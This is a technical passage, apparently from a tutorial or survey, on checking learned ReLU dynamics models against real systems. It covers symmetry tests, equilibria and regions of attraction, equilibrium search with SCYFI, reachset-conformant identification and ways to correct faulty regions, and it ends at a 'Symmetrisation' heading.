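Failing the test indicates an error in the model only if the true system has the symmetry, and real systems often have less symmetry than they appear to. Morandi and colleagues count a symmetry only if every part of the problem has it, including the object's shape, mass, material and surroundings, and the task.

One example is a square cloth on a table. The shape alone has 16 symmetries, counting rotations, reflections and turning the cloth over. A hem makes one edge heavier, which leaves only four. A weave with different threads in its two directions rules out any symmetry that swaps the directions. Gravity and the table rule out turning the cloth over. Only a single mirror reflection and leaving the cloth as it is satisfy all these conditions.

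A bent rod or a steady draught can break a pendulum's only reflection symmetry. Recordings of a symmetric pendulum can also be lopsided. If the sensor reads 1° when the pendulum hangs at rest, a model that fits the data perfectly has its equilibrium at 1° and fails a test that reflects through zero. Reflecting about the measured resting position corrects for this offset.

Small real asymmetries are almost inevitable, and they accumulate over a rollout just as model errors do. Suppose the true system in the offset example is 0.9x + 0.005. Its ten-step backward set runs from −0.380 to 0.193, with an asymmetry measure of 0.65, and a perfect model would have the same set. For the ten-step set to be completely one-sided, the offset has to exceed about 0.015. A one-sided result is therefore evidence of a model error only if the engineer can rule out a real offset of that size. For other systems,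 the engineer can set a threshold in the same way, by estimating the largest plausible real asymmetry and computing how lopsided it would make the backward set, and then investigate only results beyond that.

Symmetry may also fail in only part of the state space. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) give the example of an obstacle that blocks one route to a goal but not the rotated route in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*. They prove that assuming symmetry everywhere can cause errors far from the obstacle. The error in the estimated long-term reward can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, where γ is the factor by which future reward is discounted at each step. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100.

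Chang and colleagues look for places where symmetry fails by training two one-step predictors on the same data, one with the symmetry built in and one without. Where the real system is symmetric, both can fit the data. Elsewhere, the symmetric predictor can learn only an average over the transformed situations, so their predictions differ. The program treats the largest differences as signs of broken symmetry.

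Comparing the unconstrained and symmetric predictors could also help explain a lopsided backward set, but disagreement alone does not show which predictor is right. If the training data cover only one side, the unconstrained predictor has to extrapolate to the other, and the two may disagree there even if the real system is symmetric. If new measurements from the region where they disagree fit the unconstrained predictor better, the asymmetry is probably real; if they fit the symmetric one better, it is probably a model error.

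## Equilibria and regions of attraction as tests of long-run behaviour

A backward reachable set describes behaviour over one time horizon. To find where a model's rollouts end up in the long run, we need its equilibria and the starting states that lead to each of them. We often know both for the real system. A damped pendulum, for example, comes to rest hanging straight down from almost every starting state, and its only other equilibrium is the upright one.

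### Solving for equilibria

In a region where the model is Cx + d, an equilibrium satisfies Cx + d = x, or

(I − C)x = d.

Vincent and Schwager solve this equation for each region and keep a solution only if it lies inside that region, where the formula holds. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of C has magnitude below one, because repeated multiplication by C then shrinks any small displacement toward zero. The 12-unit pendulum model has at most 79 regions, so finding its equilibria would mean solving at most 79 pairs of equations. Vincent and Schwager do not report these equilibria, although a displaced equilibrium could explain the one-sided backward set.

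The following system has three equilibria:

g(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1).

The map has slope 0.5 between −1 and 1, and slope 1.5 outside that interval. In the middle region, solving x = 0.5x gives a stable equilibrium at zero. Above 1, solving x = 1.5x − 1 gives x = 2, which lies in that region and is an unstable equilibrium. There is another unstable equilibrium at −2. States between −2 and 2 converge to zero, and states further out diverge.

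Suppose a model has the formula 0.8x − 0.3 for x above 1 and matches g elsewhere. Solving x = 0.8x − 0.3 gives x = −1.5, which is not above 1, so the model has no equilibrium in that region. Researchers call such a solution virtual.

Two cases need extra care. If C has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the region has either no equilibrium or a continuous set of them, a case Vincent and Schwager leave out. An equilibrium can also lie on the boundary between regions, as zero does in the two-slope network from the earlier sections, and a program that accepts only interior solutions will miss it. With two or more state variables, such an equilibrium may be unstable even if the matrices on both sides are stable. Both cases require an exact coincidence, which is unlikely in a trained network with non-zero constants.

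A model has at most one isolated equilibrium per region, so it can be too small to have all the equilibria it should. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, prove that reproducing Q isolated equilibria takes at least Q regions. P ReLU units have at most 2^P activation patterns, so a model of a system with nine isolated equilibria needs at least four units.

Equilibria are a sensitive test because a small one-step error can move them a long way. If the model's error at the true equilibrium is e, its own equilibrium is displaced by

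(I − C)^(−1) e,

provided both lie in the same region. In the earlier offset example, C was 0.9, so an error of 0.02 moved the equilibrium by 0.2. With a shorter time step, the state changes less per step and C is closer to I, so the same one-step error moves the equilibrium further.

### Growing a region of attraction

The region of attraction of a stable equilibrium contains the states from which the model converges to it. Vincent and Schwager grow it backwards from a small seed:

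1. Shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero. Near it, the model then simply multiplies the state by C.
2. Find a polytope that C maps into itself, and shrink it until it fits inside the region. Shrinking is safe because a linear map treats a scaled copy of a set in the same way as the original.
3. Compute the backward reachable set of this seed, then the backward set of the result, and so on.

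Once a trajectory enters the seed constructed in step 2, it never leaves. Each backward set therefore contains the one before, so the user can stop at any step with a valid region of attraction. Stable eigenvalues alone would not justify using the whole region as the seed, because an oscillating trajectory may leave the region before it settles, and the formula does not apply outside it.

For the system g, the interval from −1 to 1 can serve as the seed. The table lists the right-hand ends of the grown sets for g and two models. Both models are correct except above 1, where one has a slope of 1.4 and the other 1.6.

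| Backward steps | True system (1.5) | Model with slope 1.4 | Model with slope 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.357 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 1.868 | 2.018 | 1.754 |
| 10 | 1.983 | 2.207 | 1.826 |
| Limit | 2 | 2.25 | 1.833 |

After five steps, the first model's set extends past 2, which proves that the model is wrong. A trajectory starting at 2.01 converges to zero in the model but diverges in the true system. More steps can only enlarge the set, so they cannot remove the contradiction. This proof requires an exact set or an inner approximation, since an outer approximation may extend past the true boundary even when the model is right.

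A set that stops short of the boundary is not enough to show that a model is wrong. After five steps, even the true system's set ends at 1.868, because states nearer to 2 need longer to reach the seed. The second model's region is too small, and its unstable equilibrium at 1.833 proves this because the true system has no equilibrium there. Growing the set for longer would never prove it. A single rollout from 1.9 would also be enough, since it moves away from zero in the model and towards zero in the true system.

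Vincent and Schwager grew regions of attraction for a learned van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time. The oscillator's trajectories approach a closed loop in forward time. When time is reversed, every trajectory that starts inside the loop spirals in to the origin, so the loop is the exact boundary of the origin's region of attraction. Their network had two hidden layers of 20 units and predicted 0.1 seconds ahead. It had 248 regions and a stable equilibrium near the origin.

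Vincent and Schwager plotted the sets for 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 steps against the true boundary. The sets approached it as the number of steps increased, so the model gets most of the region right. But they give no measure of the remaining gap, and 30 steps cover only three seconds, so the final region could still be slightly too small.

### Invertibility as a shortcut and a test

The shortcut that reduced the ten-step van der Pol calculation from 16 minutes to one minute works only for homeomorphisms, which are continuous maps with a continuous inverse. To confirm this property, Vincent and Schwager had to check only the 248 regions of the one-step model, because a composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism.

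Any model that passes their check on the determinants of C's top-left blocks is invertible, but some invertible models fail it. For example, a quarter turn, which maps (x1, x2) to (−x2, x1), fails because the top-left entry of its matrix is zero.

If the full determinant has opposite signs in two neighbouring regions, the model must be wrong, because it folds the state space along their shared face and maps pairs of different states to the same next state. An exact step of a smooth differential equation cannot do this. The model 0.5|x|, which had a symmetric backward set in the previous section, fails this test because its slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. Enumerating the regions already produces the determinants, so the test takes almost no extra work.

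### Two resting places for a taxiing aircraft

Vincent and Schwager's largest example simulates an aircraft that should follow a runway's centreline at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the distance from the centreline and the heading error. One network produces a small camera image from the state, a second chooses a rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the state 0.2 seconds later. Together they form the 93,298-region ReLU network from the earlier sections.

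Vincent and Schwager found two stable equilibria and one unstable one. They grew a region of attraction around each stable equilibrium for 51 steps, or about ten seconds. At most one of the two can be on the centreline with zero heading error, so the loop has a stable equilibrium where the aircraft should not settle. They do not discuss where it comes from.

We cannot answer that question from the equilibrium equation because it contains only the combined map. In a simpler loop, the next position is p + u, the controller sets u to minus half the observed position, and the observation should equal p. If the learned loop has a false equilibrium at p = 3, the observation network may output 0 there, the controller may output 0 when it receives 3, or the dynamics network may output 3 even though u is −1.5. The combined map outputs 3 at p = 3 in all three cases.

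For the aircraft, the equations of motion are known, so an engineer could separate the parts as follows:

1. Look at the heading error θ and the rudder angle u at the equilibrium. The distance from the centreline changes at a rate of v sin θ, where v is the speed, and the heading changes in proportion to tan u. Both θ and u must therefore be zero at a real resting state. If the model rests with a heading error of 1°, the dynamics network is wrong, because the real aircraft would drift sideways at about 9 centimetres per second.
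2. If both are zero but the aircraft is off the centreline, place it there in the flight simulator and give the controller the simulator's image. If the controller still chooses zero rudder, the controller is at fault. If it steers back, the observation network produced a misleading image.

Small errors in several networks can also combine to create an equilibrium that no single network's error would produce alone. Replacing the networks one at a time with the simulator or the known equations would show whether the equilibrium depends on more than one of them.

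### Searching without listing every region

Many researchers who fit models to time series use piecewise-linear recurrent networks. The basic form is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h,

where A is diagonal and the max applies to each entry of z. The state z may have more variables than the recording. With M variables there are up to 2^M regions, one for each combination of signs, so solving for an equilibrium in every region soon becomes impractical.

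Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced a faster search, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points):

1. Pick a region at random and solve its equilibrium equation.
2. If the solution lies in that region, record it as a real equilibrium.
3. If it is virtual, move to the region where the solution lies and solve again.
4. After a success or a set number of attempts, restart from another random region.

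In the model with 0.8x − 0.3 above 1, a search that starts above 1 first finds the virtual solution −1.5. This lies below −1, so the search moves to that region and finds the real equilibrium at −2. It finds the equilibrium at zero only if another random start falls between −1 and 1.

SCYFI also finds cycles, in which the model repeats a sequence of k states. It picks a trial region for each of the k states, combines the k affine maps and solves for a state that the combined map returns to itself. There are up to 2^(Mk) combinations of regions. In networks with two state variables, the number that SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew only linearly with k. In larger networks with one planted equilibrium, the effort depended on the eigenvalues but usually grew far more slowly than the number of regions.

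Eisenmann and colleagues could prove fast convergence for SCYFI only under restrictive conditions on the weights. With enough random starts, SCYFI almost surely finds every equilibrium, but a user cannot know in advance how many starts are enough. Each equilibrium it finds is exact, so finding even one that the real system lacks proves that the model has an error. If SCYFI fails to find an equilibrium that the real system has, the model may still have it. Proving that the model lacks it requires a complete list of the model's regions, which marching provides for small models.

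In the same paper, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network on voltage recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. At one stage of training, its output closely resembled the cell's spikes, but soon afterwards its rollouts diverged to minus infinity. They traced the change to a bifurcation in which an eigenvalue approaches 1 and an equilibrium or cycle moves off to infinity. For an equilibrium, this follows from (I − C)x = d, whose solution can grow without limit as I − C approaches a singular matrix. A small weight update can therefore change the long-run behaviour completely, so the equilibria of an earlier version of a model are a poor guide to the final one, and the search should be run once training has finished.

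### Boundaries, cycles and the Lorenz system

When a model has two stable equilibria, the boundary between their regions of attraction often runs through a saddle, an unstable equilibrium that attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. The boundary then consists of the states that converge to the saddle, called its stable manifold. Computing this manifold gives the final boundary directly, so it can reveal a region of attraction that is too small.

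Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, start from a saddle found by SCYFI. In the saddle's region, the manifold is flat and the eigenvectors of C give its directions. Their program samples points on this piece, follows them backwards into neighbouring regions and fits a flat or curved piece to the points in each region. It repeats this until the manifold crosses the whole area of interest.

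They compared the results with two known systems. The Duffing oscillator can settle at either of two equilibria, and the trained network's boundary between the two regions of attraction agreed with the true system's trajectories. For the Lorenz system, a network with three state variables and 20 hidden units had a saddle below the two wings of the butterfly-shaped attractor, as the true system does. The saddle's manifolds closely resembled those computed from the original equations. The Lorenz comparison was visual, but it is impressive because the training data came only from the attractor and did not cover that part of the state space.

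The method needs an invertible model, so Eisenmann and colleagues added a training penalty for regions whose determinant is negative. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories cross, made almost all determinants positive. It had little effect on accuracy for the Lorenz system and sped up training on a damped oscillator with ten variables. In chaotic systems, however, a manifold can fold into a fractal, which the method's flat and curved pieces cannot represent. The program also misses any boundary whose saddle SCYFI did not find.

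Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend these tools to models that predict a rate of change. An equilibrium of such a model is a state where the rate is zero, and it is stable if the eigenvalues have negative real parts. They find a cycle by solving simultaneously for the time it spends in each region and the point where it crosses one chosen boundary. This took under 15 seconds for models with fewer than 40 state variables and 30 ReLU units.

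They too trained on the Lorenz attractor alone and plotted the model's equilibria against the true ones. Their model trained on recordings from a cortical neuron had both a spiking cycle and a stable equilibrium, as did Eisenmann and colleagues' 2025 network, which was trained on recordings from the same source. Many cortical neurons have two such states, but neither group tested whether this cell could rest as well as spike. The stable equilibrium is a prediction that an experiment could check.

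### False and missing equilibria

*Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) compares two pretrained networks that infer a system's dynamics from example trajectories. FIM-ODE outputs the rate of change at any given state, and ODEFormer outputs a formula for it. The table gives some of their errors on systems with known equilibria.

| System | True equilibrium | Learned model | Long-run effect |
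|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless pendulum | Centre at (0, 0), so swings keep their size | FIM-ODE: unstable spirals near (0, 0) | Small swings grow |
| Chemical reaction (CDIMA) | Unstable spiral at (1.78, 4.17) | ODEFormer: stable spiral at (1.69, 4.64) | Oscillations near it die out instead of growing |
| Two competing species | Stable at (3, 0), where one species survives | FIM-ODE: stable near (1.08, 0.46) | Both species survive |
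| Two competing species | Unstable at (0, 0) | Neither model finds it | Wrong behaviour near extinction |

The ODEFormer result is more secure because its formulas have almost exact equilibria, where the predicted speed is below one millionth. FIM-ODE uses smooth units, so the equation for each affine region does not apply. The program instead searched for states where the predicted speed was smallest. At the four candidates near the pendulum's resting position, the speed was between 0.03 and 0.13. These candidates may all belong to one slow area around a single equilibrium. ODEFormer also made an error on the pendulum, placing a saddle at an angle of 4.92 radians when the nearest real one is at 3.14.

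The equilibrium at (0, 0) is missing because the example trajectories did not cover that area. But equilibria can also be missing for other reasons. Tamura and Tanaka trained recurrent networks on chaotic systems, then made some of their ReLU units linear and retrained them. For Chua systems with five, seven and nine equilibria, the retrained networks placed about 99%, 96% and 81% of the equilibria close to their correct positions. For the Dadras system, which has only five equilibria, they placed 22% close to the correct positions, and the original networks had also missed some.

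They also trained networks to remember two or three bits. Every network in their comparison of equilibria had the required stable memory states, but many of the expected saddles between those states were missing. For two bits, the original networks had 37% of the expected saddles and the smaller networks had 55%, although the original networks generally made fewer mistakes on the task. The task does not determine where the saddles should be, so a missing saddle is weaker evidence of an error here than in a physical system.

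False attractors can exist alongside correct ones. *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) describes a reservoir computer (a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained) that learned to reproduce two chaotic attractors. Rollouts from 1,000 random starts also revealed a stable equilibrium between the two that belonged to neither. Slightly changing the relative weight of the two training sets produced a second such equilibrium.

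In *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025) argue that such "untrained attractors" are an intrinsic feature of learning systems with bounded states. Rollouts of such a system cannot diverge, so one that does not approach the right attractor has to settle somewhere else. A ReLU model has no such bound, and its rollouts may diverge, as the neuron model's did.

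Random starts are a reasonable way to look for false attractors in a reservoir computer, because its smooth units rule out solving for equilibria region by region. But 1,000 random starts have a 37% chance of missing a false attractor that draws in 0.1% of the starting states. In a ReLU model with few enough linear regions to list, solving the equilibrium equations in each one finds every isolated false equilibrium, however small its region of attraction. Growing an estimate of that region of attraction then gives a set of starting states for which the model's long-run prediction is wrong.

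## Comparing the model with measurements of a real system

Sometimes we have only recorded trajectories of the true system and don't know its equations, symmetries or equilibria. A model's rollout will never match a recording exactly, because sensors are noisy, disturbances act on the system, and every model is slightly wrong. It is more useful to test whether the model could have produced the recording given a small, bounded uncertainty. We add this uncertainty to the model, compute its forward reachable sets and check whether the measurements lie inside them.

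### Reachset conformance

Let W be a set of possible disturbances, one of which acts at each step:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), with w(t) in W.

A test case is a starting state and a sequence of control inputs. For test case m, let R_k^(m) be the set of outputs that this extended model can produce at step k. The outputs are the quantities the sensors measure, which may be only part of the state. The model is reachset conformant if, for every test case m and every step k, R_k^(m) contains every output that the true system can produce.

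Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, note that this property is both necessary and sufficient for carrying safety results from a model to a system. It is sufficient for the same reason that an outer approximation is enough for a safety proof. It is necessary because, without it, the system can produce an output outside the model's sets. If that output is the forbidden one, the model passes the safety check even though the system is unsafe.

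A conformant model can also prove that the system reaches a target, but only if the model's whole reachable set lies inside the target. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) point out in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* that a stable model does not guarantee a stable system. When their model left out too much of a robot's dynamics, their program often chose a controller that would have destabilised the real robot.

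Reachset conformance checks each time step separately. Trace conformance is stricter and requires one sequence of disturbances to reproduce the whole recording. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a pendulum at rest that receives a single nudge, which moves its angle to either a or −a. In the paper's discrete-time model, the angle is the same at the next step, so the reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps. A recording that jumps from a to −a passes the reachset test, although the model cannot produce it. Simulation conformance is stricter still, because the model must reproduce the measured states as well as the outputs. According to *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), the stricter properties are harder to achieve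 on robots, which have to cope with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise.

### Finding the smallest uncertainty set

Every model passes if W is large enough, so the size of the smallest sufficient W is what matters. Conformant identification finds it in three steps:

1. Choose a nominal model f, which may be a set of equations or a trained network.
2. Decide where uncertainty enters, for example in the next state, the sensor reading or the constants inside the network.
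3. Solve the following problem, where y_k^(m) is the output measured at step k of test case m:

minimise the sum of size(R_k^(m)) over all m and k,

subject to y_k^(m) being in R_k^(m) for every m and k.

The usual choice for W is a zonotope with a centre c, fixed directions g_i and adjustable lengths α_i:

W = { c + α_1 λ_1 g_1 + … + α_p λ_p g_p : every λ_i in [−1, 1] }.

For a linear model, this turns the problem into a linear program. Replacing each product α_i λ_i with a new variable β_i that satisfies −α_i ≤ β_i ≤ α_i keeps the constraints linear. For a nonlinear model, Lützow and Althoff replace f with its linear approximation along the nominal trajectory.

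The earlier offset example is small enough to solve by hand. The true system is 0.9x and the model is 0.9x + 0.02. A recording that starts at 1 continues with 0.9 and 0.81, while the model predicts 0.92 and 0.848. The measurements are therefore 0.02 and 0.038 below the predictions. With W running from c − α to c + α, the constraints are

−0.02 = c + β and −0.038 = 1.9c + 0.9β′ + β″,

where β, β′ and β″ all lie between −α and α. The smallest solution is c = −0.02 and α = 0. If the method fixes c at zero, the smallest solution is α = 0.02.

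### How calibration can hide a bias or expose it

Both solutions give conformant extended models, but they treat the same error differently. This argument is a derivation, not an experimental result. Every residual (the measured next state minus the predicted one) is −0.02. With a free centre, W is the single point −0.02, which gives the size and direction of the bias. With the centre fixed at zero, W runs from −0.02 to 0.02, so the constant error looks like noise that could push the state either way.

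The centred version pays for this with wider sets. From a starting state x, its reachable set after T steps runs from

0.9^T x to 0.9^T x + 0.4(1 − 0.9^T).

The true trajectory, 0.9^T x, is at the lower end of this set at every step. The user can therefore still detect the bias with a centred W, but only by checking where the measurements fall inside the sets. Random noise would normally scatter them on both sides of the middle. Requiring trace conformance would not reveal the bias, because the centred W allows a constant disturbance of −0.02.

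An off-centre W does not prove bias either, because its ends depend on the most extreme residuals. If noise spreads the residuals between −0.03 and −0.01, and one faulty sensor reading adds a residual of 0.05, the free W runs from −0.03 to 0.05. Its centre is then 0.01, which has the wrong sign. The average residual is less sensitive to a single reading, so both W and the average are worth computing.

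A single W can also miss an error that changes sign across the state space. If the model is 0.95x and the true system is 0.9x, the residual is −0.05x. For states between −1 and 1, the smallest W runs from −0.05 to 0.05, which is centred on zero. Calibrating W separately gives −0.05 to 0 for positive states and 0 to 0.05 for negative states, and neither interval is centred on zero. This error passed every symmetry test, so measurements can reveal faults that those tests miss.

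Calibrating each region separately is especially important for trained networks. Changing the constants in a network's last layer shifts all its predictions equally, so at a minimum of the mean squared error the average residual on the training data is zero. A constant offset like 0.02 would remain only if training stopped early or the new recordings came from different conditions. But an error that is positive in one region and negative in another can remain even after good training. For a ReLU model, groups of neighbouring affine pieces are a natural choice of regions if each group contains enough measurements.

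The published methods differ in whether they let the centre move. Liu and colleagues do, as do Lützow and Althoff for linear models. For nonlinear models, Lützow and Althoff fix the shift at zero because optimising it would add nonlinear constraints, although the user can include the centre among the model's unknown parameters. The two methods from November 2026 use zero-centred sets throughout, so a user who wants to detect bias has to examine the residuals separately.

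### Experiments

Lützow and Althoff tested their 2024 method on simulated data from four systems, where they could compare the identified sets with those of the true model and its true uncertainty. The table gives the average ratio of the sets' sizes. A run counts as a failure if the method found no conformant model or the ratio exceeded 100.

| Known in advance | Method | Relative size | Failures |
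|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and where uncertainty enters | Linear program | 1.00 | 0% |
| Equations only | Linear program, uncertainty added to the output | 1.88 | 0% |
| Form of the equations | Fit parameters first, then W | 1.02 | 4% |
| Form of the equations | Fit parameters and W together | 1.49 | 11.5% |
| Nothing (nonlinear systems only) | Search for formulas with small squared error, then fit W | 12.68 | 29.6% |
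| Nothing (nonlinear systems only) | The same search, but the last 5 of 100 rounds minimise set size | 6.53 | 0.1% |

The last two rows are directly relevant to learned models. Lützow and Althoff added the final five rounds because some formulas with small prediction errors in training produced extremely large reachable sets. For example, a formula might divide by a number that is close to zero only for inputs missing from the training data. A set of inputs is much more likely than a sample of recordings to include such a case.

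Lützow and Althoff also used recordings from EDGAR, a self-driving research vehicle. They calibrated W on 84 recordings of six steps each and tested it on 304 recordings of ten steps. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements with known vehicle parameters and 93.6% with fitted parameters. Enlarging the uncertainty sets by a factor of 1.2 raised these figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and a factor of three was enough for the reachable sets to contain every measurement. With fitted parameters, all the uncertainty sets had small non-zero centres. By the argument above, these could indicate bias, but Lützow and Althoff do not investigate them.

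In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (November 2026) apply the approach to a neural network that predicts the pressure in a car brake on a test bench. The network has 16 tanh units and predicts the next pressure from the last ten measured and commanded pressures. They allowed uncertainty in the constants of all 16 units, in the predicted pressure and in the sensor reading. The linear program set 16 of these 18 uncertainties to zero, leaving only those in one hidden unit's constant and in the sensor reading. The resulting sets contained every measurement from eight recordings, but they had used the same recordings for training and calibration, so this shows only that the linear program worked.

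Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested a physics-based model of the same brake more stringently. They calibrated it on six of the recordings, and its reachable sets also contained the other two. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller and made a new recording. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose faster than the old sets allowed, so one recording was enough to show that the model no longer fitted. They enlarged W, which restored conformance but treated a systematic change in behaviour as extra uncertainty.

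The paper also proves that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant model. For a loop made of several networks, like the taxiing aircraft's, an engineer could therefore calibrate a separate W for each part. If one part's W is unusually large or off-centre, the error may be in that part. Calibrating the parts separately usually gives wider reachable sets than calibrating the whole system at once, as it did for the brake when the pressure network fed its predictions into a separate friction model.

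The other November 2026 method, ConfID, handles all three kinds of conformance with the same type of linear program. In one experiment, the real pendulum was 5% longer than the model's. At an angle of 0.3 radians, this error is equivalent to an unmodelled angular acceleration of about 0.14 radians per second squared, which is larger than the simulation's random disturbance of up to 0.1. The error always has the same sign as the angle, but ConfID represents it as zero-centred uncertainty. After calibration on 200 recordings, the reachset-conformant models contained 99% of unseen recordings. ConfID therefore covered the model error, as intended, but its coverage figures do not show that the model's pendulum length is wrong.

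### Behaviour the model lacks and behaviour it invents

A conformant model's reachable sets must contain the system's behaviour, but they may also contain behaviour the system never shows. Suppose the true system multiplies its state by 0.5 at each step, the model multiplies it by 0.9, and the user knows only that the starting state lies between −1 and 1. After five steps, the model's set runs from −0.59 to 0.59 and the true one from −0.03 to 0.03. The model is conformant without any W, even though its set is about 19 times as wide as the true one. A false equilibrium can also go unnoticed if no recording starts in its region of attraction.

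Reachset conformance also lets a model cover a recording with outputs that never occur together in one trajectory. ConfID's reachset-conformant pendulum models contained almost all the unseen measurements but could not reproduce any unseen recording as one trajectory, because the linear program had used different disturbances for each time step. Models calibrated for trace conformance reproduced 98% of the recordings. On a simulated quadrotor, the trace-conformant sets were only 1% wider than the reachset-conformant ones, and the simulation-conformant sets were 67% wider.

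Comparing candidate models helps to limit invented behaviour, because a model that needs a smaller set to explain the same measurements is usually more informative. Liu and colleagues compared six models of a six-joint robot arm. Including the dynamics of the program that estimates joint velocities made the reachable sets 7 to 14 times smaller, depending on the joint. Without those dynamics, the simpler model had needed more uncertainty to explain the measurements. A large W can therefore be a sign of systematic error even when it is centred, although real noise can also make W large.

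### What a finite set of recordings can establish

If the starting state is right and the sensor works, one measurement outside the model's reachable set shows that the model does not conform to the real system, but no finite number of measurements inside the sets can prove conformance, because the next test case may behave differently.

With an assumption about how the recordings arise, we can at least estimate how often a new one will fit. The recordings are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that any reordering of them is equally likely. Suppose W has a single adjustable length. The most extreme of the n recordings then determines W, and a new recording falls outside only if it is more extreme still. By exchangeability, the chance that the newest of n + 1 recordings is the most extreme is at most 1/(n + 1). When the linear program adjusts p numbers, Lützow, Urbano and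 colleagues prove that the probability of containing an entire new recording is, on average over possible data sets, at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

The proof also requires that the program have a unique solution and that the size of the sets be measured on test cases independent of the calibration data.

This guarantee needs far more recordings than the brake experiment had. The physics-based model had six adjustable lengths and six recordings, so the bound would be only 14% even if all the conditions held. The network had 18 lengths and eight recordings, which makes the bound negative, so it gives no guarantee. The paper acknowledges that a useful guarantee would need many more recordings, with varied inputs. All eight recordings used the same commanded pressure, so they are not exchangeable with recordings of gentler or harder braking.

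A stronger guarantee is possible if the recordings are independent draws from the same distribution. For a pendulum model with five adjustable lengths, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff calculate that 500 recordings guarantee at least 95% coverage, unless the recordings happen to be unusually easy to cover, which has a probability of less than one in a million. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. To check the theory, they identified 2,400 pendulum models from simulated data. Five fell below a coverage level that, according to the theory, up to 1% of the models (24) could miss.

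Such guarantees apply only to situations like those in the data. In a test with recordings from an industrial robot, the trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of unseen cases on average, slightly above the guaranteed 97%. But both the calibration and the test cases were short windows drawn at random from the same 34 trajectories, so the result is little evidence of how the models would perform on a new kind of movement. A model that is wrong only in a rarely visited region can still meet a 95% guarantee, since nearly all of its failures may fall in the remaining 5%. To look for systematic errors there, the engineer has to record more trajectories in that region and calibrate W on them separately.

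## Correcting the model once an error is found

A mismatch between reachable sets identifies starting states that the model gets wrong. The fault may lie in a region that the rollout enters many steps later. For a ReLU model, finding that region takes little extra work, because the reachable-set calculation has already listed the regions and their affine maps.

### From a faulty set to a faulty region

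One can take a starting state in the model's backward set whose mirror image is outside it, run the model from both states, note which region each rollout is in at every step, and compare the maps of opposite regions. If a model is symmetric under reflection through zero and uses Cx + d in one region, it must use Cx − d in the opposite region.

The system with three equilibria from the section on regions of attraction is a simple example. It has slope 0.5 between −1 and 1 and slope 1.5 outside, and one of its models has slope 1.4 above 1. In that model, a start at 2 enters the middle interval after five steps, while a start at −2 stays there. The model's maps are 1.4x − 0.9 on the right and 1.5x + 1 on the left, so they differ in slope and in the size of the constant. The middle region is its own mirror image and passes the comparison. The fault is therefore in one or both of the outer regions,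 and a measurement can show which. At x = 2 the true system stays at 2, but the model predicts 1.9.

In a trained network, the region boundaries are rarely mirror images of each other, so the mirror image of one region may overlap several regions. A program can compare the maps on each overlap. For the pendulum, it should use the one-step model, which has far fewer regions than the 50-step model.

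Recorded data allow a similar comparison without any symmetry. With two state variables, an affine map has six numbers and each recorded transition gives two equations, so three transitions determine the map if there is no noise and their starting states are not all on one line. In a region with no training data, the network is extrapolating. As future work, Vincent and Schwager propose using the list of regions to judge where a network is likely to generalise well. Counting the training states in each region would be a simple start.

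Many pairs of regions will differ slightly, so it helps to rank them by their effect on the final state. Let s(x) = f(x) + f(−x) be the one-step asymmetry. Compare the rollout from x with the mirror image of the rollout from −x. The gap between them starts at zero. At each step, the model multiplies the existing gap by a matrix C_t and adds a new asymmetry s_t, so after T steps the gap is

the sum over t of C_(T−1) … C_(t+1) s_t.

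Here s_t is the asymmetry at the mirrored rollout's state. If the two states being compared lie in one region, C_t is that region's matrix. Otherwise, C_t is the average of the matrices of the regions crossed by the straight line between the two states, weighted by the length of the line in each region. Summing the terms for each pair of opposite regions gives that pair's contribution. Replacing s with the measured errors f(x) − g(x) in the same formula lets us rank regions by their contribution to the real error.

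In the example, s_t is −0.1 at all five steps, and each later step multiplies that contribution by 1.4. The first step therefore contributes −0.384 to the final gap of −1.095, and the last contributes −0.1. Later steps contribute more in a system that shrinks errors. For the offset model 0.9x + 0.02, the last of ten steps contributes 0.04 and the first about 0.015.

A slower but more direct test is to replace the map in one region and recompute the backward set. The two-slope network has a ten-step backward set from −0.931 to 0.287. Changing its negative slope to 0.9 gives ±0.287, and changing its positive slope to 0.8 gives ±0.931. The true set is ±0.508, so both corrections are wrong even though they restore the symmetry, and symmetry alone is not enough to show that a correction is right.

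### Six possible corrections

| Correction | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrise the trained model | Twice the hidden units for a reflection, no retraining | Exact symmetry |
| Add mirrored training data | Twice the data for a reflection, then retraining | None, but usually much less asymmetry |
| Build the symmetry into the network | A new design, then training from scratch | Exact symmetry |
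| Collect new data in the flagged regions | Experiments on the true system, then retraining | None |
| Edit the weights directly | An optimisation problem | The chosen conditions, if a solution exists |
| Penalise large reachable sets in training | A reachability calculation at each training step | None about accuracy |

### Symmetrisation

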